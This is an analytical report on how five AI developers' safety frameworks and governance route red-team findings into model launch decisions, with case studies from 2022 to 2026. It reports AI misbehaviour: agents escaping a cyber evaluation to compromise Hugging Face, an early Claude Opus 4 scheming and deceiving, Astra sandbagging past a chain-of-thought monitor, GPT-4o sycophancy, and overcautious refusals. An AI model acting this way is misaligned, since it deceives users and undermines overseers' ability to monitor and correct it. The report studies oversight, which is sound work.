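| Google | Automated attacks on Gemini | Prompt injection | Google DeepMind | Not established | 2025: DeepMind's paper on prompt injection |
| Meta | Testers of Llama 3 | Cyberattacks and harmful content | Not established | Not established | July 2024: Meta's Llama 3 report |
| Microsoft | AI Red Team, with EXTRA | Security, misuse, harmful content and alignment | Not established; in security in early 2023 | Not established | 2026: Microsoft |

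## The written rules on launches, 2023 to 2026

A company's written rules determine whether the person who first hears about a fault through its reporting lines has to act on it before a launch. Under the rules at all five companies, findings about severe risks go to senior management or an internal review body, which decides what to do. No company's rules give a red team a veto, and most don't cover harmful content that falls short of catastrophe.

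Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early frameworks and found that all of them set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards were inadequate. It also found that the companies had only expressed an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

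### OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive decides

OpenAI set out its first rules in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a draft from December 2023. The draft made the Preparedness team responsible for running evaluations, gathering proposed safeguards from other departments and reporting to a new Safety Advisory Group. The team also managed safety drills and worked with the Trustworthy AI team on outside audits. The framework graded risk from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

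The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) took effect that April. It dropped the low and medium grades, which OpenAI said had played no part in its practical work, and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability creates an unprecedented route to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI tracks these capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

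A test result takes this route to a decision:

- a. Staff run automated tests on every covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
- b. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by human experts.
- c. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those protections work and what risk remains.
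- d. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards.
- e. OpenAI's leadership, defined as the chief executive or someone he designates, makes the decision.
- f. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

A human red-teamer's finding is less certain to reach a report than an automated score. Every covered model takes the automated tests, but expert red-teaming is optional at the second step. Red-teamers also attack the safeguards, and those results can go into the Safeguards Report. A finding that the automated tests missed goes into the Capabilities Report only if whoever writes the report considers it noteworthy. OpenAI's 2025 version no longer names a team for either report.

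The Safety Advisory Group has more standing than a single tester, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group advises at a senior level, and the chief executive decides whether to launch. Leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so the group can't hold up a launch by declining to meet or asking for one more test.

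The advantage of this arrangement is that one identifiable person answers for the decision, and a committee of specialists can't stop the company through indecision. But that person also answers for revenue and for keeping up with competitors, and he can accept whatever risk remains. One useful protection for testers is that any employee can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. A red-teamer can therefore find out whether the group took a finding seriously.

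### What OpenAI's board can do

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees launch decisions, in May 2024. Obsolete reported that its members included Sam Altman, who makes those decisions, along with the chief scientist and the heads of security and preparedness. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, according to the company's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman left the committee, which gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI addressed its safety concerns.

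OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed, kept the committee under the nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, and confirmed that it could halt a release that the company's own thresholds would permit. Altman can't overrule the committee, which makes this power the closest thing to a veto at any of the five companies.

Under the 2025 framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports from leadership. But the framework doesn't list what leadership must show the committee before each launch, or give red-teamers a way to reach it directly. An employee who thinks the company has broken the rules can use its policy on raising concerns, but a tester who merely disagrees with the Safety Advisory Group's judgment has no way to appeal.

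Leadership also has some room to decide when the rules apply. They cover every "frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release, and in April 2025 the company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't one, according to Obsolete. The Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases under the framework. Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

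### A Critical model before Critical rules

The 2025 framework left unfinished its most important rule, the one for models that reach the Critical threshold. OpenAI would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls, and it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, pointed out that the response to Critical capabilities was still missing.

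OpenAI had to deal with that gap in August 2026. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the framework. On September 1, *Path to Astra* formally designated the model Critical and set out the safeguards the company now required.

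OpenAI thus worked out its Critical safeguards when it already had a candidate model, which is when the pressure to choose standards the model can meet is greatest. But it didn't ignore the old rule. It paused a significant number of Astra workloads until they could meet stricter security requirements, and let others continue once they met them. This was milder than a complete halt, though at that point OpenAI had only concluded that Astra *might* be over the threshold.

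The August rules also give working staff a power that the Preparedness Framework does not. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". Pausing is therefore the default, and staff don't have to persuade the chief executive first. The rule applies to the training, testing and internal use of models, so it can delay a launch only indirectly.

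On September 28 OpenAI proposed a similar change for whole training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies make. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

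By November 18 OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It describes the higher levels of review loosely, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every covered deployment. If "may" is deliberate, some reviews could end at a lower level, with a person the November post doesn't identify. The word could equally be loose drafting in a blog post, and a revised framework should settle which it is.

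### Anthropic: from a promise to pause to published risk reports

Anthropic's initial commitment was the strictest. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels, called the protections they required AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The policy also created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees how the company applies it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the role in 2024.

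Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described itself as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Staff wrote a report on the model's capabilities and, where necessary, another on its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges that its own two reports parallel Anthropic's. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided together whether to deploy the model. Before deployment, they had to share the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors.

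Unlike OpenAI's rules, this chain required a second person to sign off on a launch along with the chief executive, and it required the chief executive to inform the board beforehand. Neither requirement made the red team independent. Kaplan, the second signatory, mainly led the science that produces the models, so he had his own interest in releasing them, though he also understood test results better than most directors could.

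Anthropic could also change the standard itself shortly before a release. Version 2.2 revised only a footnote, removing sophisticated insiders from the threats that the company's third level of security had to withstand, according to Anthropic's changelog. The company published it eight days before launching Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under that level. The revision may have been reasonable, since hardly any company can stop a determined employee with legitimate access.

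Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy now centers on recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, with procedures for outside review of those reports. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The new version drops the promise to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

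Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included this change in a list of complaints about Anthropic that thezvi reproduced in October 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also named costly decisions the company had made for safety, including withholding its Mythos-class models from general release for about four months while it built stronger cyber safeguards. That example is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic will no longer slow down, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that whether it does now depends more on who is in charge and what competitors are doing.

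For a red-teamer, the change matters most in a dispute over a launch. Under version 2.2, someone with evidence of a catastrophic capability could point to a sentence that barred the launch. Under version 3, their stronger argument is that the company will have to defend its decision in a Risk Report that outsiders may review. Anthropic (2026) says the new measures are meant to increase "the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". Outside review can be useful. Thezvi notes that METR questioned a risk report's methodology while agreeing that the risk was low. But a reviewer who objects to a report can't withhold approval of the model.

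Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 8, 2026, and it still has a section on governance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably still make launch decisions, since the February rewrite mainly changed what the company has to publish and promise.

### Google: a council for the safety case, a forum for the launch

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. Staff run "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold set below each level. Google (2025) told the OECD in a transparency report that the threshold should flag a model that may reach the level before the next round of tests. If progress is faster than expected, Google can test more often or move the threshold.

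A model that sets off the alert needs a response plan. Under the 2025 versions of the framework, the plan goes to a senior governance body, such as DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against the company's principles. Once a model reaches a critical level, Google can make it generally available only after the appropriate body judges the safety case adequate.

The launch decision goes to DeepMind's Launch Review forum. Google says the forum "approves" releases, which gives it the power to block them, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. But Google doesn't name the forum's members or the executive who could overrule it, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal would stand if appealed to Google's chief executive.

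Alphabet, Google's parent company, involves its directors less directly. The AGI Futures Council, made up of Google executives and Alphabet board members, advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of very capable AI. It considers technical safety and security priorities, but its remit is strategy and does not include approving particular models.

Outside evaluators also supply findings. Google says they design their own tests and report "periodically" to the internal team and governance groups. Periodic reports are adequate for a problem that develops over months, but an evaluator who finds something serious shortly before a release would need a faster way to report it.

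### Meta and Microsoft: executives sign off

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Under the framework, Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and assesses how much a model would contribute to them. If the model would uniquely enable such an outcome and Meta can't reduce the risk, it stops development. If the model would help significantly but not make the outcome possible by itself, Meta doesn't release it until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

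Under Meta's framework, research and product teams review the risk assessment, with other specialists as needed, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Product staff therefore have a formal role in judging the risk of a model that their own products may depend on. OpenAI credits the framework with helping to shape its own five criteria for choosing which risks to track.

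Microsoft published a Frontier Governance Framework in the same month, a name OpenAI later used for a different document. Microsoft's framework covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. Staff run a quick assessment to see whether a model may be approaching a dangerous capability and, if so, a deeper one. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring its rating down to medium or low. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, receive the assessments with a recommendation and make the final decision.

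The AI Red Team can contribute to those assessments, but Microsoft's rules give the decision to people above the team, who can delegate it. Their choice of delegate matters because someone from the division that sells the model would have a product to ship, unlike someone from the Office of Responsible AI.

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve a release by either company if the model exceeded a certain level of capability. On paper this was an unusually strong check, because a product team at one company needed the agreement of people employed by the other. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes the whole route to a deployment decision without mentioning the board or Microsoft, though the board may have continued under a separate agreement.

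### A severe cyber finding two weeks before release

A hypothetical case shows how these rules would work under pressure. Fourteen days before a new model's planned release, with the public announcement already scheduled, a red team gives the model ordinary hacking tools and a single instruction to break into a well-defended test network. The model finds an unreported flaw, writes an exploit for it and gets in without human help.

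At OpenAI, the argument would be over how hardened a target the model can attack. A model has High cyber capability if it can automate complete attacks against "reasonably hardened targets", and Critical capability if, given only a general goal, it can carry out novel attacks from start to finish against "hardened targets". If the model is rated High, OpenAI needs stronger security, protection against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, protection against a misaligned model. The model might still launch on time if an earlier model's safeguards already cover the risk, because the framework allows their reuse. If the model is rated Critical, OpenAI must have Critical safeguards in place even to continue development.

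The Safety Advisory Group could use its fast-track procedure, but two weeks may be too short to choose between the two readings. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation for Astra. In the meantime, OpenAI can treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as its *Frontier Governance Framework* says it has done before out of caution. The chief executive would make the final decision, and the board committee could stop him if it learned of the finding in time.

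Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold that would trigger specified safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have delayed the release because of the company's general promise about catastrophic harm, but the red team couldn't have cited a threshold that the model had crossed. Under Version 3, the company is supposed to explain its reasoning, and the red team's finding would belong in a Risk Report.

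Google's early warning system should have caught the problem sooner, since the alert threshold leaves a margin. If it hadn't, staff would need a response plan. They would also need a safety case that the governance body accepts if the model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The Launch Review forum could refuse the release or approve a smaller one. Google normally starts with internal testing, then moves to trusted testers and a small share of users, so it has options besides launching or cancelling.

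Meta would have to decide how much the model contributes to a catastrophic attack. The demonstration resembles one of the outcomes in Meta's framework, so the company would at least hold the model back until it had reduced the risk. Once people can download a model, as they could with Llama, Meta can't monitor their use or add a filter later. OpenAI says evaluators should try retraining a model before the company releases its weights, because an attacker could do the same.

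Microsoft's staff would rate the risk, add safeguards, test again and send a recommendation to the executive officers. The framework would permit deployment only if the risk fell to medium or below.

All five companies would probably take the finding to someone senior within the two weeks. The red team would have the most trouble proving which threshold the model had crossed, and it would have no formal power to insist on the stricter reading. The people who define terms such as "hardened" therefore have more influence over the launch than the red team does.

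### A harmful-content finding below the thresholds

The rules are much weaker for a more ordinary fault. In a second hypothetical, two weeks before release, testers pose as a 15-year-old. In one in five long conversations, the model recommends a starvation diet and suggests ways to hide it from the child's parents.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't cover dangerous diet advice, even though it could kill someone. To become a tracked risk, a harm must be severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with tools available in 2021. Such advice was easy to find long before then. The framework wouldn't cover it even if the model gave it to a million teenagers, because the company chose criteria for sudden or irreversible catastrophes. Staff would have no duty to write a Capabilities Report or inform the Safety Advisory Group.

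OpenAI (2025) explained before an AI summit in Paris that its platform safety teams write usage policies, monitor the models in use and pass what they learn to the teams that work on safety earlier in development. These arrangements may well lead to a fix, but they cover only what users may do and how staff respond after release. They do not require a named person to approve the model before launch, so the tester can only advise.

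The 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion as a risk. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its rules for model behavior and its bans on political campaigning. As a result, testers lost a formal route to the Safety Advisory Group for findings that a model was very good at manipulating voters. The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 brought the subject back as "harmful manipulation", though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after deployment will often work better than tests before it.

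The most relevant written rule is Google's, which requires "additional testing and mitigations" before the company releases a product to people under 18. Google also tests each application against its content policies, and the results help "inform launch decisions". In the hypothetical case, the testers could argue that the product hadn't met the requirements for teenagers, and the reviewers could withhold approval for that age group without delaying the release to adults. Google doesn't publish a pass mark, so whether one bad conversation in five is too many remains a matter of judgment.

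Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns catastrophic harm, so it doesn't apply to this finding. The Safeguards team would try to improve the model's refusals, but the policy doesn't give the team power to hold the release.

At Meta, the answer depends on the product. Meta's 2025 framework doesn't apply, but the partly automated risk review for apps such as Instagram can set requirements that a team must meet before launch. At Microsoft, the finding would go to the product team. If the use was sensitive enough, it would also go to the Office of Responsible AI, whose review could block the launch.

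Someone harmed by the advice might sue, and a regulator might investigate. This gives companies a strong reason to fix such faults, but lawsuits and investigations come after the harm and go through lawyers, so they are little help to a tester with two weeks left.

### What California and the EU require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they review test results and safeguards when they decide to deploy a model, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff follow these processes. Developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers. The law lets each company choose who makes the deployment decision, so a developer can comply without giving its red team any authority.

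The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and independently checking that it is effective. Companies must also give the people responsible enough staff and money. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in other ways.

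OpenAI's response shows how little of this developers have to publish. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* makes one subsidiary responsible for compliance in California and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible in the EU. OpenAI Ireland's directors oversee systemic risk for EU purposes. Readers have to go back to the Preparedness Framework for the decision on a deployment. The document also lists the head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to it, although by August nobody publicly held that title.

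The legal document sets its bar for harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is lower than the thousands of casualties in the older Preparedness Framework. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, "the model is not deployed" without further safeguards. The legal document's capability descriptions for cyberattacks, however, closely follow the older framework's High and Critical thresholds, so the same model would probably meet the thresholds in both documents.

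SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. OpenAI has published two frameworks and designated the newer one for that purpose. OpenAI (2026) says that the older one, the Preparedness Framework, remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. California could find it harder to penalize the company for breaking one of those additional promises because they are in the older document. However, the newer framework refers to the older one for details of deployment governance, so a lawyer could argue that SB 53 also requires OpenAI to follow those rules.

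Anthropic separated its promises first, according to Calvin. In the list that thezvi reproduced, Calvin says its "frontier compliance framework" is weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that can be fined for missing an ambitious target has a reason not to set one. But the separation also means that courts may be least likely to enforce the promises that are most useful to red-teamers.

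The table places each company on a scale of advice, escalation, gate and veto, according to the authority its published rules give testers. It also names the people who hold the higher powers. For Meta and Microsoft, it uses the 2025 severe-risk rules.

| Company | Testers' authority over a severe-risk finding | Who holds the gate | Who can overrule the gatekeeper | Harmful content below the thresholds |
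|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Escalation, through reports to the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a person he designates | The board; its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release | Advice |
| Anthropic | Escalation, through reports to executives | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under version 2.2, probably still | Not established; the board and trust had to be told before deployment under version 2.2 | Advice |
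| Google | Escalation to a governance body | Governance body for the safety case; DeepMind's Launch Review forum for the model | Not established | Escalation to launch reviewers, who hold a gate, with added requirements for under-18s |
| Meta | Escalation to a leadership team | The leadership team | Not established | Advice on models; a partly automated risk review can set conditions for apps |
| Microsoft | Escalation, through assessments and a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates | Not established | Advice to product teams; escalation to the Office of Responsible AI for sensitive uses |

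## Launches that show what a finding could do, 2022 to 2026

The public record of eight launches between late 2022 and autumn 2026 is detailed enough to compare the written rules with what people did. In 2022 Microsoft ran a trial without the required review, and in April 2025 OpenAI overrode testers who had doubts about an update. Test results changed the terms of an Anthropic launch in May 2025 and stopped the launch of an OpenAI model in September 2026.

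### Microsoft tries GPT-4 on Bing users in India, late 2022

In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot on some users of its search engine, Bing, in India. Roose (2024), in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's claim that Microsoft hadn't obtained the required approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. He said the board learned of the test through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to prevent a wider release.

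Microsoft at first denied that the Indian trial had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. It also said that the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but approved them later. Kokotajlo had the central claim second-hand, but Microsoft's admission makes it solid.

OpenAI's directors learned of the missed approval by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, according to Hagey (2025) in the Wall Street Journal article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

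Users seem to have noticed Bing Chat's rudeness before any reviewer did. In November 2022, a user complained on Microsoft's public support forum about a rude chatbot called Sydney, the internal name for Bing Chat. Microsoft red-teamed the product at length before launching it in February 2023, but ten days later it limited conversations to five turns because long ones confused the model.

The joint board had formal power to block a release, but only if somebody submitted the model to it. A product team can easily persuade itself that a small trial in one country isn't yet a release. The record contains no evidence that a red-teamer objected to the Indian trial and was overruled.

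### Google's images of people, February 2024

Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks users were posting pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and American founding fathers, and on February 22 Google stopped the app from generating images of people. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

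Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo on February 27 that the results were unacceptable. He promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, and "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming". A few days later, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience of developers that the trouble came mostly from a lack of thorough testing.

If Brin was right, the testers either never tried ordinary historical prompts or didn't try enough of them. A security red team or a dangerous-capability evaluation would be unlikely to cover such prompts. A fairness tester checking that an image generator doesn't show only white people might have counted these pictures as a success. Someone inside Google may have raised the problem, and a manager may have set it aside, but neither Raghavan nor Pichai described such a warning.

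The public failure had more effect on the launch than any known internal finding. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the feature to return within weeks, but Google didn't begin restoring images of people until late August. In his memo, Pichai partly blamed the launch process. He reorganized the responsibility teams seven weeks later.

### One week to test GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that handles text, sound and images, on May 13, 2024. The release was an early test of the draft Preparedness Framework. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in the Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, reported that the Preparedness team had one week for its severe-risk evaluations. The company had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee told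 the Post that OpenAI had basically failed at the process.

A member of the Preparedness team gave the Post a milder account, saying that the week was enough to complete the tests but that the schedule had been squeezed and OpenAI was rethinking how it ran them. The company denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful. All the employees spoke anonymously, but they agreed on how long the testing lasted.

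The effect of the haste on the result is harder to establish. Seetharaman (2024), in the Wall Street Journal article *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, reported that safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their work. People familiar with the project told her that a later analysis found GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. The system card OpenAI published that August rated text persuasion slightly above the threshold for medium risk, a level at which the draft framework allowed release. The published score and the anonymous account may refer to different standards, so the most cautious reading is that nobody has shown that GPT-4o broke the framework's rules.

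Preparedness formally ran the evaluations but did not control the launch date. A fixed date puts most of the pressure on the testers. They can still report a bad result, but they may run out of time before finding it, and a tester who needs another week has to ask for it after the invitations have been sent.

### The update that users liked, April and May 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished sending ChatGPT users a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter them and agree with them far too readily. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, is unusually frank about the decision to launch.

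The update had passed its automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (flattering users), so the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the good results. OpenAI launched the update on the basis of those results and later called this the wrong decision.

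Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the doubters belonged to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team's final check before a release was to talk to the model and judge how it came across. A team member told the Times that this version had seemed too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Employees had set up a Slack channel about the problem.

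So the right people found the fault, and those deciding on the launch heard about it in time. This is the best-documented case before 2026 in which testers could only advise. Their evidence was also weak by the usual standards. If the metrics had been bad and the testers happy, few people would have wanted the testers' impression to override the metrics.

OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, based on qualitative signals even when user trials looked good. This addressed the point on which its testers had been overruled. OpenAI also promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and offer an optional early trial to users willing to give feedback. But the change was not part of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's post didn't name a person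 who would have to withhold approval.

### Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, May 2025

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 is the clearest early case of a team's results changing a launch without stopping it. According to Goldman, Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 because of assessments by its Frontier Red Team, then part of the policy division. The team runs thousands of evaluations in high-risk fields, and the results can determine when Anthropic tightens its controls.

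In a trial described in Claude Opus 4's system card, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to the model scored 63 percent on average, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. The groups were small and the margins of error were wide. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out the danger as it had for earlier models.

Anthropic called the designation "precautionary and provisional" and had not determined that the model crossed the threshold. Goldman describes it more strongly, as meaning that the model significantly enhances a user's ability to obtain or deploy such weapons. The difference matters for the red team's authority, because the team needed only enough evidence that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer couldn't confidently dismiss its case, rather than proof.

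Anthropic launched the model with tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and filters against requests that could help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. These measures cost money and may annoy legitimate users, but they didn't stop the launch. Developers resist a finding less when the remedy is ready and doesn't delay the release.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to release that version even inside the company. Anthropic reported the advice in the system card and wrote that it had since largely fixed the problem in training. Apollo had no power to block the model, and Anthropic released a different version from the one Apollo tested, so it neither strictly followed the advice nor clearly ignored it.

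### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI tested Astra after a serious accident. In July 2026, agents taking ExploitGym, one of its cybersecurity evaluations, broke out and compromised Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said in August that it had immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and had checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Before the accident, it had focused on monitoring the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored some training and tests that involved tools. The wider monitoring it introduced used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

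Astra was not involved in the attack. On August 6, however, OpenAI's staff concluded from several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments that they could not rule out Critical cyber capability. OpenAI announced this the next day, along with the partial pause on Astra work. That is a fast response for any large company, and the recent accident probably made it easier.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the evidence behind the final rating. The company's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, and were not allowed to offer it ideas. Astra took 29 hours to escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates a web page from the rest of the computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They had Astra attack the public release, and it succeeded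 after another 12 hours. In the kernel task, Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities, but its training data may have included some of the answers. In one task, it failed to exploit the vulnerability it had been given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unreported flaws.

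Irregular, an outside security company, found more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Because the Critical threshold depends on attacks against hardened systems, OpenAI could have cited these results to keep the rating at High. In this case, it gave more weight to its own experts' findings than to Irregular's results and chose the stricter reading.

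OpenAI still released Astra on September 3, two days after designating it Critical and 27 days after the first warning. After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, leadership decided that the protections were sufficient. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and defenders were to get access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else got a version that refused 91.5 percent of the disallowed cyber requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted the company's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

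OpenAI reported less welcome findings in Astra's system card, but they did not delay the release. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, to catch misbehavior. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI admitted that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed on purpose. The British government's AI Security Institute separately found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but ran out of time to test the model working as an agent.

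OpenAI answered that Astra showed these abilities when told to evade the monitor, and that by default it behaved better than its predecessor. In a test based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol pursued forbidden targets in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on tests that a model might recognize as tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, presented the improvement in alignment without that caution. Six days later the company amended the system card to add that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in every setting.

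The Astra case therefore shows that testers had real influence over the conditions of a launch, but it is less clear who exercised the authority. The system card refers to "internal experts" without naming their team, and The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI never said who had made the August decision. The strongest check applied inside the company, where staff could not use a new version of Astra until it had passed an alignment evaluation.

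### Meta's delay of a Muse model, September 2026

There is much less evidence about Meta's case. In mid-September, ETV Bharat reported Mark Zuckerberg as saying that Meta had delayed the launch of a Muse model, part of the family that succeeded Llama, because of safety and security concerns. He cited the delay while arguing that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

A chief executive is a better source on whether his company postponed a launch than on why, particularly when the example supports his side of an argument. The concerns could have come from a red team, from engineers worried that the model would be stolen, or from executives watching OpenAI's troubles. Without a named unit or a description of the test, the delay is no evidence that red-teamers had authority at Meta.

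### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

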